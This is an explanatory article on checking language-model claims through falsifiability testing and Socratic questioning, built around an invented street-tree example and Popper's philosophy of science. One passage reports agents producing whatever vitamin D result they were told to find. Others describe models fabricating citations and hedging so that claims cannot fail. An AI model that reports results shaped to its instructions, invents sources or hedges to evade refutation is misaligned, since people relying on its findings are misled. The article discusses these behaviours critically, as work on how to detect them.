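# Falsifiability Testing and Socratic Questioning as Checks on Claims Made by AI Systems

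## What is being checked and how the two methods work in outline

Falsifiability testing and Socratic questioning are two ways of examining a claim. Falsifiability testing means asking what would show the claim to be false, then looking for it. Socratic questioning means asking the person who made the claim to define terms, give grounds and state assumptions, while watching for contradictions. Researchers now apply both methods to artificial intelligence, especially to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Here, a claim is a statement in such a system's output that is either true or false. Often the system does its own checking, which raises the question of how much a check made inside a system can show about the world outside it.

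### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that developers set by training. They run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A later round of training uses reinforcement learning, which an OpenAI researcher described to Scientific American as rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad.

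Nothing in that basic loop checks the finished sentence against the facts. Much of the training text is true, so many answers are true. But a false sentence can have the same grammar, tone and detail as a true one, and can be just as probable a continuation. A model asked for a study of street trees can produce authors, a journal, a year and a percentage even if its training text included no such study, because text about studies contains these details. Researchers call a plausible but false statement presented as fact a hallucination.

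*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students facing a hard exam and argues that hallucination survives training in large part because of how answers are scored. Suppose a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose best guess has probability p of being right scores p points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing scores better even at p = 0.05. If each wrong answer instead loses c points, the average for guessing becomes p − c(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a three-point penalty, guessing scores better than abstaining only when p is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the benchmarks that already dominate the leaderboards, and they don't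 expect adding hallucination tests to be enough.

Human preferences add to the problem. The people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so a fabrication can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. Raters also like answers that agree with them, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists among the explanations of hallucination. It also lists a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs, though the proof does not establish how often a given model goes wrong on the questions people ask it.

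A model can check its own answers only if its internal state carries some information about whether they are reliable, and there is some evidence that it does. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites work in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false items, meaning that answers they gave an 80% chance of being correct were right about 80% of the time. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* states that models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct. Both may be right, since multiple-choice questions, unlike open ones, include the correct answer among the options.

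Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps with problems that take several steps, because the model computes each new token from the text so far, including the steps already written. The chain of thought is itself output, generated token by token like the answer, and may not accurately show how the model reached that answer. A step may be false, and the answer may have depended on something missing from the steps. So when a user asks a model to explain its reasoning, the model generates new text, which may or may not match whatever produced the answer.

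### The two proposals

Falsifiability testing starts from a criterion that the philosopher Karl Popper made famous, that a scientific claim has to rule something out. The checker, who may be a person or the model itself, first writes down an observation that could not occur if the claim were true, then looks for it in existing records, a new experiment or the output of a program. Finding it gives strong reason to doubt the claim. If a determined search fails to find it, the claim has survived the test but has not been proved. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose that every result from research done with AI agents, meaning models that plan and run analyses with little supervision, should come with a record of an attempt to refute it. They argue that scientists always knew they should try to refute their own findings, but doing so took time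 they could spend on the next paper. Since an agent can attempt a refutation with as little effort as it takes to produce an analysis, they see little excuse for skipping it.

Socratic questioning is named after the Socrates of Plato's dialogues, who refuted people by showing that their own beliefs contradicted each other. Applied to a language model, it is a series of questions put one at a time, with each reply used to form the next question. The questioner may ask what a word means, what the claim is based on, what it takes for granted, and whether it fits with earlier answers. A user can ask the questions, or a second model, or the same model prompted to play both parts. The procedure needs no new observations, so it takes little effort and can be used on subjects where nobody could do an experiment. It can end in a contradiction or in a clearer version of the claim.

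Suppose a model gives a city council this answer: "Cities that plant more street trees have fewer heat deaths." The claim is an invented example for practice and isn't based on any study.

Falsifiability testing means identifying a result that would show the claim is false, then checking whether that result occurred. In this case, the claim would be false if the cities that planted the most trees had just as many heat deaths per resident as the cities that planted the fewest, so the next step is to compare the death rates of the two groups.

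A Socratic questioner might ask, "What counts as a heat death? Why do you believe this? You said earlier that rich cities plant more trees and have more air conditioning. Could wealth explain the pattern?"

As worded, the claim is only that more planting and fewer deaths occur together. Most readers will take it to mean that the trees prevent the deaths, which is a stronger claim. The question about wealth casts doubt on the stronger claim but not on the pattern, so the council should find out which claim is being made.

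### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"The model has checked its answer" can mean several different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

A claim is testable, or falsifiable, if it rules out at least one possible observation. The street-tree claim meets this standard, but "Street trees help cities in the ways that matter" doesn't, at least until someone says which ways matter. The standard is easy to meet. Even "Cities with street trees have no heat deaths at all" meets it, because one heat death in such a city would show it false.

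One check is whether the claim is consistent with the system's other outputs. These may include the statements that trees shade pavements, that shade lowers temperatures and that lower temperatures save lives. All of these fit together, but they would fit together equally well if cities had planted most of their trees in suburbs with few elderly residents and the death rate had not changed.

To judge whether a claim is well supported, the checker has to look at the evidence and at how somebody chose it. Fa and Culjak ran a small demonstration on data from a large American health survey of 2017–2018. They told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and told another to find no relation. Both had to use defensible methods but could choose details such as whom to include and which other factors to adjust for. Each agent produced the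 result it was told to find. The first reported a depression score 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.068 to −0.023. The second reported an estimate of practically zero.

Fa and Culjak present these conclusions as conflicting, and as worded they do conflict, but the numbers behind them conflict much less. The second agent gave its figures per 1 nmol/L. Per 10 nmol/L, its interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which contains the first agent's estimate. Its analysis was too imprecise to tell a small effect from none. The demonstration still supports their point, perhaps better than they intended, because either result could have gone into a paper as a finding, and a reader who saw only one would not know that the instructions had determined the answer.

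Whether the street-tree claim is true depends on the cities, not on anything in the conversation. The claim can be true even if a model invented a reference for it, and careful researchers can assemble good evidence for something that later turns out to be false. Answers to the other three questions are reasons for or against believing a claim, but they don't settle whether it is true.

### Internal and external checks

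In an internal check, the model uses only its own knowledge and reasoning, as when it rereads an answer for mistakes or asks itself Socratic questions. An external check uses something the model did not produce, such as a measurement, a document, the result of running a program or another reviewer. The difference matters because whatever caused the original error is still present during an internal check. If the training text was wrong about heat deaths, the model still relies on what it learned from that text when it rechecks its answer.

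A reference can be an internal or an external check, depending on how the model produces it. Suppose the council asks for a source, and the model replies with an author, a title and a year. If the model generated the reference from its weights, the check is internal, even though it looks external, because the same process produced both the reference and the claim. The check is external if the model uses a search tool to find the paper and opens it, because words that somebody else wrote then enter the computation. The model can still misreport a paper it has opened, and the paper can be wrong, but anyone who tries to open the paper will at least find out if it doesn't exist. Cornell University researchers found citations to 147,000 fake sources in a single year, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka bilimi baltalayabilir mi?*.

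External checks also differ in how much new information they bring in. Fa and Culjak contrast two kinds of agent. An agent that writes software can run each draft against tests and discard the drafts that fail, so repetition narrows the options. An agent that analyses a fixed dataset also gets real output from the programs it runs, but it gets no new measurements, and trying more analyses mostly adds to the explanations that the data could support. Fa and Culjak conclude that in the empirical sciences only testing nature, through experiments, controls and replications, reliably reduces the number of possible explanations. That seems too strong, because data can test a claim without a new experiment if they had a chance to contradict it. For example, no one will randomly assign cities to plant trees, but a claim about how city trees affect deaths could still be refuted by death records that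 the agent had not seen when it made the claim.

### Why the matter is pressing in 2026

Human time used to limit how many plausible analyses anyone could produce, and peer review could more or less keep up, but that limit is disappearing. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model and covering 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction on which the other two relied. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 manuscripts are only those in which somebody had already found and addressed a problem, so they can't be used to estimate how many of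 the 722 are wrong.

Mathematics should be the easy case, because a computer can do much of the checking. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a machine verifies every step, for about 42% of the main results, and that the company concedes the others may contain errors. Mathematicians have to read the rest themselves, and it would help them to know how often the model fails. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told reporters that the company should publish the unsolved ones too. When nobody has checked a proof, the model's record on similar problems is a large part of the evidence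 for whether it is correct, though failures on other problems don't weaken a proof that is correct.

Checking a proof in Lean does not necessarily check the written paper that accompanies it. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* recounts how a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked a model instead. She writes in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* that GPT-5.6 Sol called at least one of the prominent October results a serious hallucination. That verdict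 also came from a language model, so it would need checking too.

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Carnegie Mellon University researchers, working with American national laboratories, found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). None of the papers met all the criteria that scientists had set. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, found that the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about one request in three on average. They may have checked other output without telling ChatGPT, for example by rerunning a calculation or opening a reference, and the messages would not show it.

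## Turning an answer into a claim that could be shown false

Asking a chatbot to check its answer achieves little if no observation could contradict that answer. Before testing it, the checker has to identify what the answer rules out. Karl Popper began working on this idea in Vienna in 1919, after some theories his friends admired started to bother him.

### Popper's criterion

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory could explain any behaviour. In Adler's theory, a man who pushed a child into the water to drown it needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, and a man who died trying to save the child needed to prove to himself that he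 dared to attempt the rescue.

Einstein's theory of gravitation, unlike Adler's theory, made a prediction that could have turned out false. It implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly displaced during an eclipse, and photographs taken in 1919 showed the displacement. Popper says that he and his fellow students were thrilled, though few of them would have said they believed the theory was true. Popper himself was impressed that the photographs could have contradicted it.

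Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, defines a theory as falsifiable if it contradicts at least one possible report of a single observable event, whether that report is true or false. The reports it contradicts are its potential falsifiers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the form of such reports as "There is an X at Y". Popper's example, in the book's opening chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, is that "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable because a report of a dry day would contradict it, while no possible report would contradict "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow".

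### Claims about all, some and most

One white raven refutes "All ravens are black", but no number of black ravens proves it, because the next one might be white. A single example proves a claim that something exists, such as "There are white ravens", but no finite search refutes it, because a white raven might be somewhere nobody has looked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as another example.

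Popper therefore puts bare existence claims outside empirical science. In reply to the objection that chemists do predict new elements, he cites hafnium, element 72. Chemists looked for it in vain until Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties, which gave them something definite to look for. Limiting the place and time also makes an existence claim easier to refute. For example, a visitor can refute "There is a white raven in the New York zoo today" by looking in every cage.

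Answers from language models often include claims that something exists, such as "There is research showing that street trees reduce heat deaths". No search can refute this claim, because the study might be in a journal that the search missed. If the answer also gives a journal, a year and a page number, a reader can refute the more detailed claim by looking up that page and finding that the study isn't there.

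The word "eventually" can also make a claim unfalsifiable. Suppose a model's output includes the claim that every city that plants trees will eventually have fewer heat deaths. If heat deaths in one city haven't fallen after thirty years, a defender can reply that thirty years is too soon. Adding a deadline makes the claim falsifiable.

Popper found probability claims harder to deal with, and conceded that they looked like "a fatal blow" to his approach. A thousand heads in a row is extremely improbable if a coin has a one-in-two chance of landing heads, but it doesn't contradict the claim that the coin has that chance. He proposed, as a rule of method, that scientists should treat extremely improbable results as ruled out, and should give up a probability claim when they can reproduce a systematic deviation from it.

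The same problem arises when a model attaches a confidence level to its answers. Suppose it gives 20 answers, says it is 90% sure of each, and gets only 10 right. If each answer had a 90% chance of being right and the errors were independent, a result that bad or worse would occur about 7 times in a million. Such a result is still possible, so somebody has to decide beforehand how improbable a result must be before it counts against the model. Statisticians have rules for setting that threshold, but they can't be applied to a single answer, because "90% sure" is consistent with both a right answer and a wrong one.

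### How much a claim rules out

Falsifiability comes in degrees. Popper calls one claim more falsifiable than another if it has all the other's potential falsifiers and some of its own. For example, "All planets move in circles" rules out more than "All planets move in ellipses", because a circle is a special kind of ellipse. Any orbit that refuted the claim about ellipses would also refute the claim about circles, but a non-circular ellipse would refute only the claim about circles. Either claim would also rule out more if it covered all heavenly bodies with closed orbits instead of just planets.

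Comparing claims by what they rule out doesn't always show which is more falsifiable. "All planets move in circles" is more precise than "All heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in ellipses", but it covers fewer bodies. Each rules out something the other allows, so neither is more falsifiable.

A claim that rules out more is less likely to be true, if nothing else is known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper concluded from this that science should prefer improbable theories, because they are more informative and easier to test. This complicates the scoring of language models. The exam-style scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise encourages models to guess, but a score that only counted errors would instead encourage them to make claims so weak that they can hardly be wrong.

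### Screening an answer

Popper's requirements for scientific theories can be arranged into steps for testing a chatbot's answer, though he gave no such procedure himself. Suppose a model tells the city council: "Street trees help cities cope with heat. A 2021 study found fewer heat deaths in cities that planted more of them, so planting is the best use of the heat budget." As before, the example is invented.

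The system first splits the answer into single claims that make sense on their own. In this example, the claims are that street trees help cities cope with heat, that a certain study exists and reported a certain result, that cities with more planting do have fewer heat deaths, and that planting is the best use of the budget. The word "so" adds the claim that the study's result supports the recommendation. A program that splits the text only at full stops and commas will probably miss this claim. Splitting matters because a compound claim is false if any part is false, and someone who refutes the whole may not know which part failed.

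Next the system settles what the claim's terms mean. A heat death could be a death whose certificate names heat as a cause, or one of the deaths in a hot week above the usual number for that time of year. The two definitions give different totals, so a defender who chooses between them after seeing the data can pick the one that saves the claim. Popper lists changing a definition among the ways of evading refutation.

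The system then names the population, the size of the effect and the dates. Size can matter, as it did in the test of Einstein's theory of gravity. Popper notes that older physics, combined with one theory of what light is, also predicts about half of the shift in stars' apparent positions that Einstein predicted, so merely finding a shift would not have distinguished the two theories.

The system can now write down the observation that would refute the claim. It also has to check that the observation contradicts the claim, which is easy to get wrong. A model might offer "a city with many street trees and some heat deaths", but that is consistent with a claim about fewer deaths. One way to check is to suppose the claim is true and ask whether the observation could still occur. Popper insists that people agree on what would count as a refutation before they look.

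The last step is to state who could make the observation, from which records and by when.

The street-tree claim starts as "Street trees help cities cope with heat", which rules out nothing. If deaths fall, a defender can credit the trees, and if deaths rise, the defender can say that they would have risen further without the trees.

The claim "Cities that plant more street trees have fewer heat deaths" could be shown false, but the evidence needed depends on how it is read. If it applies to every pair of cities, it is almost certainly false, because one city that planted more trees than another but had more heat deaths would refute it. If it is about averages, one such city wouldn't refute it, and the checker needs figures from many cities. The claim also leaves unclear whether to count total deaths or deaths per resident.

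With everything filled in, the claim might read: "Rank the country's 50 largest cities by street trees planted per resident from 2017 to 2026. In the summers of 2027 to 2029, the top 25 taken together will have a rate of heat deaths, counted from death certificates, at least 10% below that of the bottom 25." This rules out a higher rate, an equal rate and even a rate 4% lower, which the claim about averages allows. A national statistics office could check it in 2030 using the cities' planting records. If the council has to vote this year, the system could write a similar claim about past summers, provided the model hasn't already seen the figures.

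The fifty-city claim is more precise than the general claim about averages, but by Popper's definition it isn't more falsifiable, because it covers far fewer cities. The opposite pattern in another country would count against the general claim but not against the fifty-city claim. The council may also care more about whether trees would save lives in its own city than about those fifty. Wealth could still explain the whole pattern, as the Socratic questioner suspected. If the claim is that the trees prevent deaths, the system has to rewrite it so that it would be false if the difference disappeared among cities with similar wealth and air conditioning.

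### Where the screen misleads

A fabricated citation passes every step of the screen because it names an author, a journal, a year and a page, which anyone with access to the journal can check. "Some research suggests a benefit" does much worse, though it may well be true. A developer who used the screen to measure quality would therefore reward invented detail. Passing means only that a claim can be checked, so someone still has to look up the citation.

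Some good claims fail this screen. No observation contradicts "There is no largest prime number", which mathematicians settle by proof. "By heat death we mean a death for which the certificate names heat" is a decision about how to use a term. "The council should protect the elderly first" is a moral claim that no measurement refutes, although the council may have factual reasons for it that can be screened separately. Popper also put mathematics and logic outside the empirical sciences, and he denied that falsifiability was a test of meaning. He credited untestable ideas, such as early speculation about atoms, with helping science develop. A system that deleted every claim that failed the screen would lose many good ones. It would do better to send a theorem to a proof checker and a moral claim to the people who have to decide.

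Existence claims also need a different approach. "Some input makes this program crash" fails the strict criterion if there are infinitely many possible inputs, because testers could try inputs forever without refuting it. Knowing that such an input exists is still very useful, so it makes sense to ask the model for one and run the program on it.

A model's answer can also include a refuting observation that nobody can make. "On the night of 14 July 1995, flats on streets without trees were hotter than flats on streets with trees" is falsifiable in Popper's sense, since thermometer readings could have contradicted it. But the council can't use that test if nobody put thermometers in the flats. Popper describes a similar case in which someone reports white ravens at the zoo and the birds die before a visitor arrives. He says the report was still testable in principle, and the visitor can question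 witnesses and look at documents. Some claims have no witnesses or documents, so the screen includes a question about who could make the observation.

Hedging can also make a claim impossible to show false. "Street trees may reduce heat deaths in some cities under certain conditions" is compatible with any result, because any failure can be blamed on the conditions. Popper calls it a soothsayer's trick "to predict things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail". A model that has learned to avoid errors can easily do so by hedging. But uncertainty is often real, and forcing a model to sound certain would be worse. A range such as "between 2% and 12% fewer deaths" expresses uncertainty and still rules out a rise.

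### Announcements that outsiders can't check

In *The Refutability Gap*, Elchanan Mossel (2026), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that many reports of language models making discoveries or reasoning as people do fall short of being rigorous scientific claims because they leave out what a critic would need to refute them.

He points to several omissions. Outsiders can't search the training data, so they can't tell whether a "new" result was already in it, perhaps in another language. Developers keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Reports rarely include the full exchange between the scientists and the model, which would show how much the scientists contributed. They also tend to omit failed attempts and don't show what the same people could have achieved with the same resources but no AI.

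Whenever somebody credits a discovery to an AI system, Mossel wants the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model and the complete record of prompts and responses made public. Even careful work falls short of this standard. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, on 67 research problems. Mossel praises the choice of problems and the time limit, but complains that the report omits the full history of prompts and failures and the total amount of computation.

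Splitting a typical announcement into single claims shows where he is right.

| Claim | What would refute it | Who could look |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is correct | A step that doesn't follow | Any expert reader |
| The result is new | An earlier publication | Anyone who knows the literature |
| The result was not in the training data | A copy in the data | Usually only the developer |
| Nobody gave the model the key idea | The idea in a prompt | Whoever has the full record |
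| The model solves most problems of this kind | A list of mostly failed attempts | Whoever has the full record |

Every claim in the table has a potential falsifier, so all of them are falsifiable as Popper defines the word. Mossel overstates his case when he says that such announcements fail Popper's principle. He shows that, for some of the claims, only the people who made the announcement can look for the falsifier. That is still a serious objection, and it has some support in Popper's work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Popper required that different people be able to test the observation reports used to refute a theory.

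Some of Mossel's examples count against the stronger version. In 2022 DeepMind reported that its AlphaTensor system had discovered superhuman algorithms for multiplying matrices, and Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer then showed that standard search methods could find some of them. In 2023 researchers claimed 2.2 million new crystal structures from a system called GNoME. Experts, including the chemist Anthony Cheetham, objected that many of these were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds. Neither system was a language model, and the critics could challenge both announcements without searching any training data.

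Outsiders can sometimes test claims about reasoning too. Mossel cites a 2024 study in which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in mathematics problems and found that models did worse. If a model can solve a problem only with the original numbers, that is good evidence that it was relying on memory. The models in that study are now old, but anyone can repeat the test on a newer one.

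Access to a model's internals allows other tests. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which researchers have labelled as reasoning. Such a feature may respond only to words that often accompany reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* proposes inserting words into text to see what activates the feature, and searching for counterexamples to the label. The public models that Mossel demands would make such tests easier.

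Making training data searchable, as Mossel demands, would achieve less than it seems to. He concedes that a result could be in the data in a form that is hard to recognise, so an unsuccessful search wouldn't prove that the result was new. Secrecy also protects sceptics who say "It must have been in the training data somewhere", because that is an existence claim and no outsider can refute it while the data stay closed. Nobody can search everything a human mathematician has read either, yet journals publish human discoveries as new. Mossel could fairly answer that no human has read as much text as these models were trained on.

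Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics "in one shot" in May 2026. Checking the proof cannot test the words "in one shot", because a proof can be correct however many attempts came before it. A log showing earlier failed attempts on the same problem would refute that part of the claim. The complete record of prompts and attempts therefore seems more useful to ask for than a rerun, even if the developer has kept the original version of the model. Because a program picks each token partly by chance, a failed rerun wouldn't refute the claim that the model solved the problem once, though it would count against a claim that the model solves such problems reliably.

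## What a passed or failed test shows

Suppose that in 2030 the national statistics office publishes the figures for the fifty cities. The 25 that planted the most street trees have the same rate of heat deaths as the other 25, so the claim that their rate would be at least 10% lower is false. The council can't tell from these figures alone whether it can also drop the idea that street trees prevent heat deaths.

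### Where the blame falls

The claim that trees prevent heat deaths doesn't imply anything about those figures by itself. To get a prediction out of it, someone has to add auxiliary assumptions. The trees planted since 2017 must have survived and grown enough to give shade. Doctors must record heat deaths in the same way in all fifty cities. The heat must have been about as bad in both groups, and the residents must have been similar in age, wealth and access to air conditioning. If C is the claim, A₁ to Aₙ are the auxiliary assumptions and O is the predicted observation, the reasoning runs:

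1. If C and A₁ to Aₙ are all true, then O occurs.
2. O does not occur.
3. So at least one of C, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't single out C. The fifty-city claim, however, is about the figures themselves, so it is false if the office counted the trees and the death certificates correctly.

The physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, illustrates the problem with an experiment on polarised light. Franz Neumann had assumed that such light vibrates parallel to its plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, light and dark bands should appear when a beam and its reflection overlapped in a certain way. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener's prediction also assumed that the vibration's average kinetic energy determines the light's intensity. Henri Poincaré showed that physicists could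 keep Neumann's hypothesis if they measured intensity by average potential energy instead.

Duhem thought that a physicist with a failing theory was more like a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from the symptoms of the whole body, than a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. He adds that anyone who blames one hypothesis is implicitly vouching for all the others, so the verdict deserves no more confidence than the other hypotheses do.

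Duhem saw this as a difficulty for physics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American philosopher Quine extended it to all beliefs and wrote that "Any statement can be held true come what may" if people change enough of their other beliefs. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, and sees none there, could keep the belief by deciding that he is hallucinating. Quine thought most people would give up the belief instead, because they prefer to disturb their other beliefs as little as possible.

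Quine's version goes further than Duhem's. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's view does not imply that people can always save a hypothesis by adjusting other assumptions. That seems right, because the adjustment may also be false and can often be tested separately. If a defender blames a failed test on the size of the trees, the council can measure them.

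### Repairs that predict something

Astronomers twice defended Newton's theory by proposing an undiscovered planet, but only the first planet existed. The theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, so Adams and Leverrier gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets and calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit didn't fit either, so astronomers proposed a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the sun. Nobody found it, and Mercury's orbit remained unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity. Duhem trusted scientists to use good sense in deciding when to give up a hypothesis, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that good sense would have been little help here.

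In *Science as Successful Prediction*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1970) calls a repair theoretically progressive if the repaired theory keeps whatever was unrefuted in the old one and also predicts a new fact that the old theory made improbable or ruled out. If some of the new predictions turn out to be right, the repair is also empirically progressive. Lakatos calls a repair degenerating unless it is both. The Neptune repair met both conditions. The Vulcan repair also made a real prediction, but the prediction failed.

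The council can apply the same standard when a model defends the street-tree claim against the 2030 figures, by asking what each defence predicts and then checking it. If the model says the trees are still too small, then among the heavy planters, cities that chose fast-growing species should have fewer heat deaths than cities that chose slow-growing ones, which the original claim gave no reason to expect. The model might instead say that doctors in the greener cities are more careful to write "heat" on death certificates. In that case, the trees' benefit should appear when statisticians count deaths from all causes above the usual number in hot weeks. "Other factors must have offset the benefit" predicts nothing until someone names the factors. A language model can produce a page of such defences in seconds, so the fact that it offers one means very little.

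Lakatos went further and held that no experiment refutes a theory until somebody has a better one to replace it. Until then, he thought, an apparent refutation shows only that nobody has yet found a way to rescue the theory. This standard may suit Newtonian mechanics, which nobody could sensibly discard over one planet, but it is too strict for a claim about fifty cities, because the council can drop that claim before anyone has explained the result. The standard also has no deadline, since Lakatos concedes that confirming a new prediction may take indefinitely long.

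### Surviving a test

Suppose instead that the heavy planters have a heat-death rate 14% lower than the rest. The fifty-city claim has passed, and Popper would say that the result corroborates it. By "corroborates" he meant only to report how the claim had performed so far. He thought people should ask what tests a hypothesis has withstood instead of how probable it is.

In an argument excerpted in *Popper's Deductivism*, Popper says that probability doesn't solve the problem of induction, which is how past observations could justify a conclusion about cases nobody has observed. Using past observations to make a general claim probable requires a principle that connects the two, for example that patterns seen so far will probably continue. That principle needs support as well. Supporting it with more past observations requires another principle, and so on without end. The alternative is to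 accept the principle without any evidence from experience, which Popper also rejects.

But the council still has to decide whether to plant trees. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argues in *Rational Prediction* (1981) that if corroboration is only a report on the past, it gives people no reason to use a tested claim to predict anything. Many incompatible claims fit the same evidence. "Cities that plant more trees have fewer heat deaths" fits the figures for 2027 to 2029, and so does "Cities that plant more trees had fewer heat deaths until 2029 and will have more from 2030". A council that believed the second claim would stop planting. Everyone would choose the first claim, but Salmon asks what justifies a follower of Popper in doing so.

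Popper's answer, which Salmon quotes, is that nobody should rely on any theory, because nobody can show that a theory is true. Popper still thought it rational to prefer the best-tested theory as a basis for action, because he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. John Watkins, defending Popper, added that a person who has to choose has "nothing else to go on". Salmon replies that the person could toss a coin or pick the hypothesis with fewer letters. If Watkins meant that there was no other rational basis for choosing, he was assuming what he had to prove. Salmon adds that someone could defend trust in fortune cookies the same way, by saying that nothing is more rational. He concludes that science can't make predictions without induction.

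The British philosopher David Miller, who defends Popper's view under the name critical rationalism, rejects Salmon's demand. Miller (2007), in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, calls it an ancient mistake to think that justification matters to rationality. He thinks the question of what theories are based on has no answer, and he wants to ask instead how to expose their faults. In his view, a rational person guesses and then looks for errors in the guess. Miller (2012), in *Machine guessing I*, says that machine learning sheds little light on the problem of induction, although it might seem to be a counterexample because it extracts patterns from data.

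Other philosophers of science doubt that this is enough to act on. According to *David Miller and Rationality without “Good Reasons”?*, Miller holds that rational action requires arguments but not good reasons. The article rejects this position as too radical even by Popper's standards. Schramm, in *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist ‘Induction’*, argues that critical rationalism either leaves the problem of induction unsolved, as he thinks Miller's version does, or becomes a form of induction itself. *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (2020) finds an inconsistency between Popper's advice about action and his answer to the problem of induction. In *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism* (2014), Miller himself lists several areas in which critical rationalism has no account as clear as its solution to induction.

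Miller's position may well be consistent, but it is not much use to someone who asks a chatbot whether a claim has survived checking, because that person usually wants to know whether to rely on the claim.

### False but close

Popper later argued that science could progress even if all its theories were false, because a false theory might be closer to the truth than the one it replaced. The same idea applies to many answers from language models. If the heat-death rate in the heavy-planting cities is exactly 8% lower, then "exactly 9% lower" and "exactly 90% lower" are both false, but the council would be much better off believing the 9% claim.

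Popper defined closeness to the truth in terms of a claim's consequences, meaning everything that follows logically from it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains, one claim is closer to the truth than another on his definition if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false consequences without losing any true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false claim is closer to the truth than another. Smith (1984), in *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude*, also credits John Harris.

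*Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a short proof that works for any two false claims. Here it is for the two claims about heat deaths.

Unlike the 90% claim, the 9% claim implies that the rate is less than 50% lower, which is true. It also implies that the rate is more than 8% lower, which is false. Together these imply that the rate is more than 8% but less than 50% lower, a falsehood that the 90% claim doesn't imply. So the 9% claim can't imply the extra truth without also implying an extra falsehood.

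Looking for fewer falsehoods doesn't help. The 90% claim implies that the rate is more than 80% lower, a falsehood that the 9% claim doesn't imply. But the 90% claim therefore also implies the statement "If the rate is more than 8% lower, it is more than 80% lower". This statement is true, because in formal logic an if-then statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, as it is here. The 9% claim implies the "if" part, so if it also implied the whole statement, it would imply the falsehood too. It therefore can't avoid the falsehood without failing to imply this truth.

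Counting only a statement's true consequences is a poor way to measure how close it is to the truth, though Popper was tempted to do so. By that measure, "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" is closer to the truth than "There are nine planets", because it implies more, including more truths. A model could raise the score of any false answer by adding made-up claims to it.

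The proof rules out Popper's definition but not the ordinary idea of closeness. The council can still say that one estimate is off by 1 percentage point and the other by 82, but only if it knows the true figure. Closeness therefore doesn't help someone who has only a list of the tests that a claim has passed.

### How hard the test was

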